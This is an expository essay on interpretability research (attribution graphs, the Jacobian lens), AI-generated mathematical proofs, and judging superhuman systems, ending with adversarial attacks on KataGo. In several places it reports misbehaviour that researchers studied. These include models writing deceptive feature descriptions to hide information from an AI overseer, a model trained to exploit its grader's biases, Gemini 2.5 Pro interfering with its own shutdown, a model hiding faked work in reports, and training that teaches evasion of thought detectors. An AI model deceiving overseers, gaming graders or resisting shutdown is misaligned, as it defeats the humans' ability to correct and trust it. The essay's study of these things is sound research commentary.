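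The "6 + 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Haiku had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995, so the last digit comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature, Haiku gave 1998 instead. They had predicted and changed its behaviour in a case quite different from the one they used to work out the mechanism.

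They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, while gradient descent separately shaped its method of adding. A child could use Haiku's explanation to add other numbers, but it fails as an account of Haiku because nobody could use it to predict an answer of 98.

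Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a different structure. They started from how language models represent numbers and found waves like those in the small addition network, which they read as a version of the Clock method. Ameisen and colleagues think both accounts describe largely the same computation. But some of the features they found, such as one for sums beginning with 9, don't fit the waves, so neither account is clearly simpler, and more than one explanation can fit a network anyway.

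### What the graphs leave out

The examples above are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even then they uncovered only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained researcher can often see the main steps in a graph within ten minutes and the overall picture within two hours, but each new prompt needs its own explanation.

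Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a trail that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why. The stand-in had learned from ordinary text and copied Haiku badly on text like this. Such failures matter because people who want to misuse a model are especially likely to write strange prompts.

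The method also takes attention as given. Asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, Haiku chose option B, 1945, and the graph traced its answer to a feature that marks text following the letter B. That doesn't explain how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer, because attention had selected that option. The researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they had to search for them by hand.

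A graph shows only the active features, but an inactive feature can be just as important. When someone asks Haiku about a person, a "can't answer" feature is active by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin. To explain why Haiku invents a fact about someone, they have to explain why the "can't answer" feature was off.

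The interventions are also weaker tests than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues hold the layers they alter at fixed values, so some effects within those layers agree with the graph automatically. They therefore put most weight on changes in Haiku's actual answers. They usually alter several features at once and report the layer where this has the largest effect. In a broader check, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse in later layers.

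### Labels that people supply

No part of the weights is labeled "Texas". A researcher supplied that label after reading the texts on which certain features were active, deciding what the texts had in common, and grouping the features. One of these features responds to texts about law and government in Texas, and the researchers ignored the part about law because it didn't matter for the prompt about Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groups they wanted.

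Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object that readable substitutes for a model bring in concepts from outside, which people then mistake for the model's own. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were each active on some of the prompts, but none that was active on all of them. A group of these features labelled "say 'during'" would therefore exist mainly in the researchers' description.

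The objection is strongest for labels that nobody has tested. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. If "Texas" had been the wrong label, exchanging those features for "California" would have been unlikely to produce "Sacramento". But a weaker test would miss many wrong labels. If suppressing a group makes "Austin" disappear, the group matters, but "Texas" may not be the best word for it. People may also have no word for some features, as with the chess concepts that grandmasters tried to learn from AlphaZero.

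Pafla and colleagues also want explanations that people can act on. They imagine a clinic that sends patients with chest pain to a cardiologist the same day if they score at least 2 points. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart trace has 1.5 points, and a raised blood level of the protein troponin adds 1. A nurse can see at once that a raised troponin result would send this patient to a cardiologist that day. A chatbot given the same facts may offer sensible reasons for its advice, but she can't tell from them how the advice would change if one fact were different. It is fair for people who use a model to want to know this. Researchers who can alter a model's features have at least some of this control, but a nurse does not.

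### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a cheaper way to read some of what goes on inside a model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose researchers slightly change the running list of numbers at some layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and makes some words a little more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The team averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

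J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

Here h(l) is the list at layer l, and h(final) is the list from which the model produces the next token. Multiplying h(l) by J(l) and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the model is ready to output, even if it never does. The team calls the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of rates of change.

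Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

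These directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and typically about 25 are active at once, but they matter a great deal for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues used another method to find the representation of each middle step, then split it into a part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping only the readable part redirected 61 per cent of answers, while swapping only the rest redirected 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the readable part from changing in response.

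Other tasks hardly depend on the readable part. The team gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. Sonnet then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the two tasks to planning where to go shopping and adjusting one's posture without noticing.

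Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 went through 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers. The lens showed these results but not how the model had added 4 and 17. This might help explain Haiku's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59, if a model can report the contents of the readable part but not the routine work elsewhere. However, the two studies used different models, and the lens can miss things. It covers only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Attempts to swap one small number for another also often failed.

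The account passed a demanding test. The researchers argued that if a model reasons with things it could say, teaching it what to say about its conduct should change that conduct. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, applying whichever of Anthropic's written ethical principles were relevant. They then had it write reports in which it could hide that earlier work had been faked, without asking it to reflect. The training lowered its dishonesty score, assigned by an AI grader, from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the readable directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22. On a second set of tasks, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

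Anthropic built the lens and the models, and the success rates all come from its own experiments. An outside explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model. Getting the same results from the larger experiments on other companies' models would be much better evidence that the division is general.

### How complete an account has to be

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole field and asks whether knowing how models work makes them safer. Researchers have found circuits for particular tasks in language models, explained how small networks do arithmetic and, by mid-2024, extracted features from models with billions of weights. They use these findings to edit the facts stored in a model, steer its behaviour and monitor it. The survey leaves open whether these methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a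 model that only pretends to share its makers' aims.

Their survey lists several ways feature extraction goes wrong. Some features never become active, and others duplicate each other. A general feature may miss cases that a more specific one covers, so that a feature for American cities leaves out New York. Training again from a different random start can also give different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared two sets of 131,000 features trained on the same data for the same model, and found that the sets shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

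Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms. They also cite recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims. A causal claim can mean that a mechanism is necessary, so the behaviour disappears without it, or sufficient, so the mechanism produces the behaviour on its own. Neither is straightforward to test in a large model. If Haiku can reach "Austin" by two routes, removing one may change nothing, even though Haiku was using it. The survey lists false confidence from a partial or incorrect account as one of the risks.

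Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. Leo Gao and others at OpenAI pursue "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to explain all of it. One of their approaches is to train networks that are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced nearly all of a network's weights to be zero, in some models about 999 out of 1,000. One network learned to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and attention then copies the type to the end of the text. Circuits in the sparse networks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

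The researchers could also disable everything else and check that these few parts still did the job. This comes closer to a full explanation than anything in the Haiku study, where error nodes always remained. But such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody has made a leading model this way. A readable small network also can't explain an existing large one unless the two work alike.

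Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer has complete accounts as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes choosing a practical problem and using the simplest method that solves it. The team had earlier tried to detect harmful requests using extracted features, but a simple probe, like those used on AlphaZero, did better, including on kinds of request it had not seen in training. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with an attempt to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team investigated by reading the model's written reasoning, without needing an attribution graph. The behaviour stopped when the team changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown took priority, so the cause was apparently that the original instructions left this unclear.

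These are good results, and they pass the test of deliberate change. But a probe finds only what someone has thought to look for, which is the main argument Lindsey and colleagues give for their own method. Once someone suspects that a model plans its rhymes, a probe can easily check, but the researchers had expected the model to improvise and learned from the graph that it planned.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanisms are the right level at which to explain a model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that people don't explain weather by following molecules, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand can hardly capture a model that fills a terabyte. They also point to more than a decade of promising methods that later disappointed. A 2023 study by DeepMind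 researchers supports their view. The researchers spent months analysing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when random letters replaced A, B, C and D as the answer labels.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across the whole network. For example, researchers can compare a model's activity when it is honest with its activity when it lies, then add the difference to its activity to make it more honest. The Jacobian lens, which averages over many texts and does not trace circuits, is some evidence that studying broad patterns is useful. But Lillicrap and Kording's objection to comparing networks with gases also applies to comparing them with weather. A broad pattern may also hide an important exception.

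Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares welcome interpretability research but think it is far from what people would need to build a superhuman AI safely. They think this would be true even if the research succeeded, because someone who finds a dangerous plan inside a model knows that there is a problem but not how to make a model without one. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts would partly train it to have thoughts that the detector misses. The reflection experiment on Haiku 4.5 shows that researchers can sometimes use what they find to change a model for the better. But that is far from a guarantee of safety, and Lindsey and colleagues say their tools could easily miss a dangerous computation.

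Dario Amodei is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, he compares the goal to a brain scan and wants researchers to be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. His best evidence is an exercise in which one Anthropic team gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with interpretability tools. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model of this kind, trained to exploit known biases in the program that graded it. One bias favored chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended adding chocolate to soup. Features for the grader's biases were active in every conversation.

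In these cases the researchers had planted the flaw, so they knew there was something to find and could tell when they had found it. With an ordinary model, finding nothing may mean that the model is sound or that the tools missed a problem. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem should reduce suspicion only slightly. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, while Anthropic had at that time extracted 30 million features from a larger one.

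### Explanations written by AI

One person would need about 278 working years to read descriptions of all 30 million features in Haiku's stand-in, at one minute each. Researchers therefore let AI write the descriptions. In 2023 an OpenAI team had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 received passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what activated the neuron. Then, given only the description, it predicted the neuron's activity on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity, and just over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8.

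This tests whether a description predicts new cases, but the cases may be too similar to expose a mistake. Jing Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions with the highest confidence later that year and found high error rates. Changing the neurons also had little or none of the effect that the descriptions implied. Ameisen and colleagues made a related mistake when they looked at ordinary texts and concluded that the "6 + 9" feature responds to any sum ending in 5. Both descriptions fit a text in which someone adds 36 and 59. It takes a sum such as 37 + 58 to tell them apart, because it ends in 5 but a "6 + 9" feature does not respond to it. The researchers could check every sum of two-digit numbers, but nobody can list every text that might activate a feature for refusing a request, for example. Ameisen and colleagues used AI-written labels as a starting point and found labels written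 by people more reliable.

Newer tools describe a model's activity at one moment in sentences. Some train one network to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct it from those words alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain much of the information in the activity. But the networks could develop a private code in which a phrase stands for something other than its ordinary meaning, and a person would then learn little from reading the text, however fluent it was. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the descriptions from such tools may also include things that are not in the activity.

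An AI that writes explanations could deliberately mislead people. Simon Lermen and colleagues had language models describe features while hiding information from an AI overseer. All the models they tried could do this, and their deceptive descriptions scored about as well as honest ones. The researchers had told the models to deceive, so the result shows an ability, not a tendency. It still gives people a reason to test explanations by altering the model, because an explanation's wording doesn't affect the result of that test. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability and procedures for validating what models say about themselves.

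Whether such explanations help people understand a model depends on what people can do after reading them. Students who learn Kepler's laws from other people still understand how the planets move. Similarly, if someone reads an AI's description of the "6 + 9" feature and correctly predicts that replacing it will turn 1995 into 1998, they understand that part of Haiku. If one AI writes the description, a second tests it and a third summarises the results as "no problems found", people may have good reason to trust the model, but they still couldn't say how it works.

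## Computer proofs that are checked but not understood

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Mathematicians trust this result, known as the four-colour theorem, but cannot check the proof by hand.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. They showed in two steps that no such map can exist.

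The first step is a count. If no more than three countries meet at any point, and the sea counts as a country, a formula of Euler's implies

Σ (6 − n) = 12

where n is a country's number of neighbours and the sum runs over all countries. Appel and Haken treated 6 − n as a charge, so a country with five neighbours has a charge of 1 and one with eight has a charge of −2. They wrote rules for passing charge between nearby countries. Passing charge around doesn't alter the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. They designed the rules so that this happens only where the surrounding countries form one of the arrangements, or configurations, on a finite list. The smallest exception must therefore contain a configuration from the list.

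The second step rules out each configuration in turn. Removing the configuration leaves a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough for the rest. If that colouring can always be extended into the gap, perhaps after swapping two colours in part of the map, the whole map needs only four. A ring of six countries around the gap has 31 essentially different colourings, few enough to check by hand, but a ring of 14 has 199,291. The list contained well over a thousand configurations, and the computer took about 1,200 hours.

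In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to read the proof of the four-color theorem. They gave up because even the part meant for human readers was too complicated, and made their own version with 633 configurations and 32 rules for passing charge. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a version of their proof that the proof assistant Coq could check from beginning to end. People now had to trust only Coq, rather than programs written for this one theorem. Gonthier also wrote that spelling everything out had helped him better understand why the proof works, much as the seL4 team learned about their kernel by verifying it.

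### Trusting a proof and learning from it

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that Appel and Haken had changed what counts as mathematical knowledge. He thought a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it. Nobody could survey their proof, so belief in it depended partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, just as a physicist's belief in a measurement does. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who is right so often that his colleagues start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had much the same logical form.

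Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only a way of checking that it is a proof, so computers give people a new way to check without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always relied on beliefs about the physical world, such as the belief that they had copied a long calculation correctly. These replies seem right about trust. The comparison with Simon was also unfair to Appel and Haken, since other people could read their programs or write new ones. The comparison is even weaker now that Coq has checked the proof.

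In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand why it is true, and that a list of answers does not give them that understanding.

Thurston had seen his own proofs fail in the same way. As a young man he quickly proved a series of important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, most other people had left the field. He thought this was partly because his papers relied on background that few readers shared, so they could learn the results but not his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching the background, and many others joined in. This is one man's recollection, but it shows that a correct proof can fail to teach people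 even when its author understands it.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however they found it. If the kernel accepts a proof that has no gaps or unusual assumptions, the formal statement is true, provided the kernel and the computer work correctly.

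This can save readers a lot of work. OpenAI published ten AI-generated results in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, points out that the release lists the exact formal statement of each of its twelve main theorems. Anyone who wants to check that these statements mean what the papers claim can read the twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

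Someone has to read the formal theorem statements, along with the definitions they use. In Lean's library, dividing by zero gives zero, which keeps division simple to handle. As a result, Lean will accept a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, although in ordinary mathematics no number does. A contradictory assumption is worse, because any conclusion follows from it. If a formal theorem begins "let n be a number that is both even and odd", Lean will accept a proof of anything about n.

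### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. If u is its velocity, p its pressure and f an outside force, then in suitable units

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

The term Δu represents viscosity, which smooths the motion, and the second equation makes the fluid incompressible. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

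On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had found such a flow. About 10,000 copies of the model had worked together for 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says such work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

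Two weeks later, mathematicians generally accepted the result because the Lean code compiled, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They had learned little from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard of Oxford said people had found it very hard to gain any understanding from it.

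There was also a dispute about the question itself. The Clay Institute's official wording lets a solver use a smooth outside force to make the flow blow up, and OpenAI's proof does so. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid with no such force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. Even a perfect translation into Lean could not have revealed this mismatch, because the official English statement itself allowed more than most experts had in mind.

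### A checked proof and a different paper

Readers of OpenAI's paper may not be reading the argument that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simpler example, the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the proof they had supplied was wrong.

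They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The paper and the code also sum different infinite series here. Elsewhere, a bound on the effect of pressure has a different formula and proof in the code. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the paper hasn't been verified in Lean, not that it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

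Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a program can solve. The result is about all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one paper with one file of code. But it means that people who want to learn from AI-written papers need to have them reviewed in the ordinary way, even when the theorems come with Lean proofs.

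### A clearer version of the Navier–Stokes proof

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have rewritten the whole argument for human readers and say they have added no original mathematics. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, construct a shrinking whirl of fluid that almost satisfies the equations. Let λ be a length that shrinks to zero as the blowup approaches. The whirl's radius is proportional to λ, its height to λ^(1−δ) and its speed to λ^−(1+δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. Its energy is then proportional to volume times speed squared:

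λ² · λ^(1−δ) · λ^−(2+2δ) = λ^(1−3δ)

The exponent is positive, so the energy in the whirl shrinks to zero even as its speed grows without limit.

This whirl does not satisfy the equations in a ring-shaped region around its core, where some momentum transport is missing. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) provide the missing transport by adding small, rapidly oscillating flows called pulses. A wave such as cos x averages to zero, but its square averages to one half, so a pulse can carry momentum on average even though its velocity averages to zero.

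Making a pulse a times stronger multiplies the momentum it carries by a². Since a² is never negative, pulses can add momentum flow in certain directions but not take it away. Lei and Ren use two families of pulses with different directions, and the possible combinations of these pulses form a cone. Part I must ensure that the missing momentum flow lies inside this cone.

The first pulses, w, leave small errors, and correcting these may require a direction outside the cone. Lei and Ren therefore add a much smaller pulse v on top of w. In simplified form,

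(w + v)² = w² + 2wv + v²

The middle term changes sign with v, so it can correct an error in any direction. The last term is small enough to leave for the next round. Lei and Ren repeat this round after round, and only the smooth outside force remains at the end.

A reader can learn this plan in a few minutes, which nobody seems to have managed with OpenAI's paper. Lei and Ren also replaced parts of the argument. They found a simpler model of the flow near the axis that explains why the core behaves as it does. They reconstruct the pressure only once in each round, while OpenAI's proof also reconstructs it at intermediate steps. Part II starts with a list of the properties it needs from Part I, so a reader can begin there without reading Part I first. Changing a proof on purpose without breaking it is good evidence that Lei and Ren understand it, though other specialists still have to check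 their version.

However, the two parts of the rewritten proof fill at least 280 pages, compared with 166 for OpenAI's. The extra pages contain explicit calculations and explanations that save readers work, just as familiar connectives do in logic, so the shorter proof was harder to understand.

Within ten days of the construction's release, other mathematicians worked out what would happen if its outside force were removed. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol show that flows sharing key properties with OpenAI's stay smooth if the outside force is analytic, meaning that near each point a power series describes it exactly. A smooth force need not be analytic. For example, the function e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0, is smooth and all its derivatives there are zero, but it isn't zero on either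 side. OpenAI's force similarly fades out faster than any power of λ near the blowup. A force of zero is analytic, so a flow of this kind would not blow up without the force. A very different kind of flow still might.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have issues and promised to publish corrections as new versions.

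The first corrections came a day later, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

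One of the results with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to have understood almost none of the 372 results so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked GPT-6 Astra what one central component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. She said the paper contained a completely new code with "some crazy recursive construction", and irrelevant citations that confused her. These were first impressions from one evening, but she is among the people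 best prepared to read such a proof.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, tried to make the collection easier to use by going through 38 families and extracting lemmas, constructions and other devices that might be useful elsewhere, along with earlier work they resemble. Xie's judgements about which devices are new are provisional, and extracting a device doesn't establish that the proof it came from is correct. But a mathematician who wants to try one on another problem no longer has to reconstruct the whole paper first.

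OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* and Hindustan Times describe what the company released and who is to check it.

| Claim | What OpenAI released | Who is checking it |
|---|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction, holds in all dimensions | The model's results | Any mathematician who wants to |
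| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast programs can solve certain logic problems, is false | A description and a Lean proof | A group including Impagliazzo and Paturi, who helped to propose the hypothesis |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation | No proof; the 1,147 pages are unpublished | Five physicists led by David Gross |

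The physicists want to be convinced that the third proof is correct before they release it. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had recommended against giving chosen people early access, partly because those people's reputations would make the claim more credible before others could examine it. Most mathematicians cannot verify the proof or learn from it until it is public.

### Whether a long proof can be understood

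Some theorems are short to state but have only enormously long proofs. If there were a rule for calculating, from a theorem's length, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a computer could determine whether any given statement can be proved by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every statement, so there is no such rule. There is also no general method for telling whether a particular theorem has only long proofs, just as there is none for finding the shortest description of a string.

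In practice, people can only try to shorten a proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how well Lean proofs in 96 projects from OpenAI's collection avoid repetition. As an invented example, suppose a proof needs the same fact ten times, and the fact takes 50 lines to prove. Proving it each time takes 500 lines, while proving it once and referring to it ten times takes 60, which saves 440 lines. OpenAI's proofs achieve on average 31 per cent of the possible saving, and those in mathlib, Lean's main library, achieve 73 per cent. In the example, the proof would take 364 lines at OpenAI's rate and 179 at mathlib's.

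Aryal also found that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without the intermediate claims they state, compared with 13 per cent in mathlib. A reader would have to work out which of these claims matter. However, OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they rely more on Lean's automatic tools. Once Aryal set this automation aside, he found them no more compressible than mathlib's. Mathlib is a high standard for comparison, because its contributors revise proofs for other people to reuse. Subject matter may also explain part of the difference. Judging by Aryal's measurements, tidying could shorten some AI proofs considerably, but the measurements can't be used to tell whether a different idea would replace most of the steps.

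AI systems seem to organise proofs differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with Euclid's own, based on which earlier results each proof relies on. Two AI proofs of the same proposition were nearly twice as similar to each other as to Euclid's, and AI proofs were more likely to differ from Euclid's on propositions with more complex proofs. This suggests that when an AI proof is hard to follow, the theorem may still have another proof that suits people better. Moshkovitz thinks the Unique Games Conjecture may have such a proof, based on a more natural code.

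The four-colour proof still needs a computer after 50 years, but much of it is easy to understand. Someone who knows its two steps can explain them and adapt the method of passing charge to other colouring problems, as mathematicians often do. Most of the proof's length is repetition, because all 633 configurations go through the same kind of test. A person can describe the test without learning its results but cannot explain why every configuration passes, which is what Thurston's colleagues still wanted to understand.

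The Navier–Stokes proof is long because it combines many different constructions. Lei and Ren's work suggests that people can understand it if someone divides it well and explains how the parts fit together. A proof with thousands of steps that each needed its own idea, like the countless rules for good play in Go, would be much harder to understand. People could learn any one step and check the rest with Lean, but no one would have time to learn them all.

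## Judging that a system surpasses people

Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof that none of them could have found, but chess players have no such check for a single move by a program that plays better than they do. They still agree that the program is better, so they must be judging it by something other than their own opinion of its moves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has explained why people can't rely on predicting a system's moves to judge that it surpasses them. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same ones. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, but can predict quite confidently that Deep Blue will win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as people become more confident of a program's strength, they become surer of the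 result and less sure of the next move. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a mind greater than a human one and was told by an editor that nobody could write that story.

Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, yet the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the spectator overlooked, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator is confident in Deep Blue because they know that it chooses its moves to win and has usually succeeded.

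For this reason, people usually judge a stronger system by its results rather than its reasons. Chess suits this kind of evidence because the rules settle who has won, even a beginner can recognise checkmate, and a program can play thousands of games. A short match is weaker evidence. Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws, but if two equally good players play three games that don't end in a draw, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning at least two. The chance that a particular one of them would win 20 such games in a row is less than one in a million.

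### How to beat KataGo

Go programs meet these conditions as well as chess programs do, but people drew the wrong conclusion from their results. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, released in 2019, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and many professionals use it to analyse games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

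This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which a human opponent cannot do. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

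The researchers trained another attacker against the corrected KataGo, and it found a better plan. The attacker places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones but fails to detect the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

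The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best people. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million steps per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour for each move.

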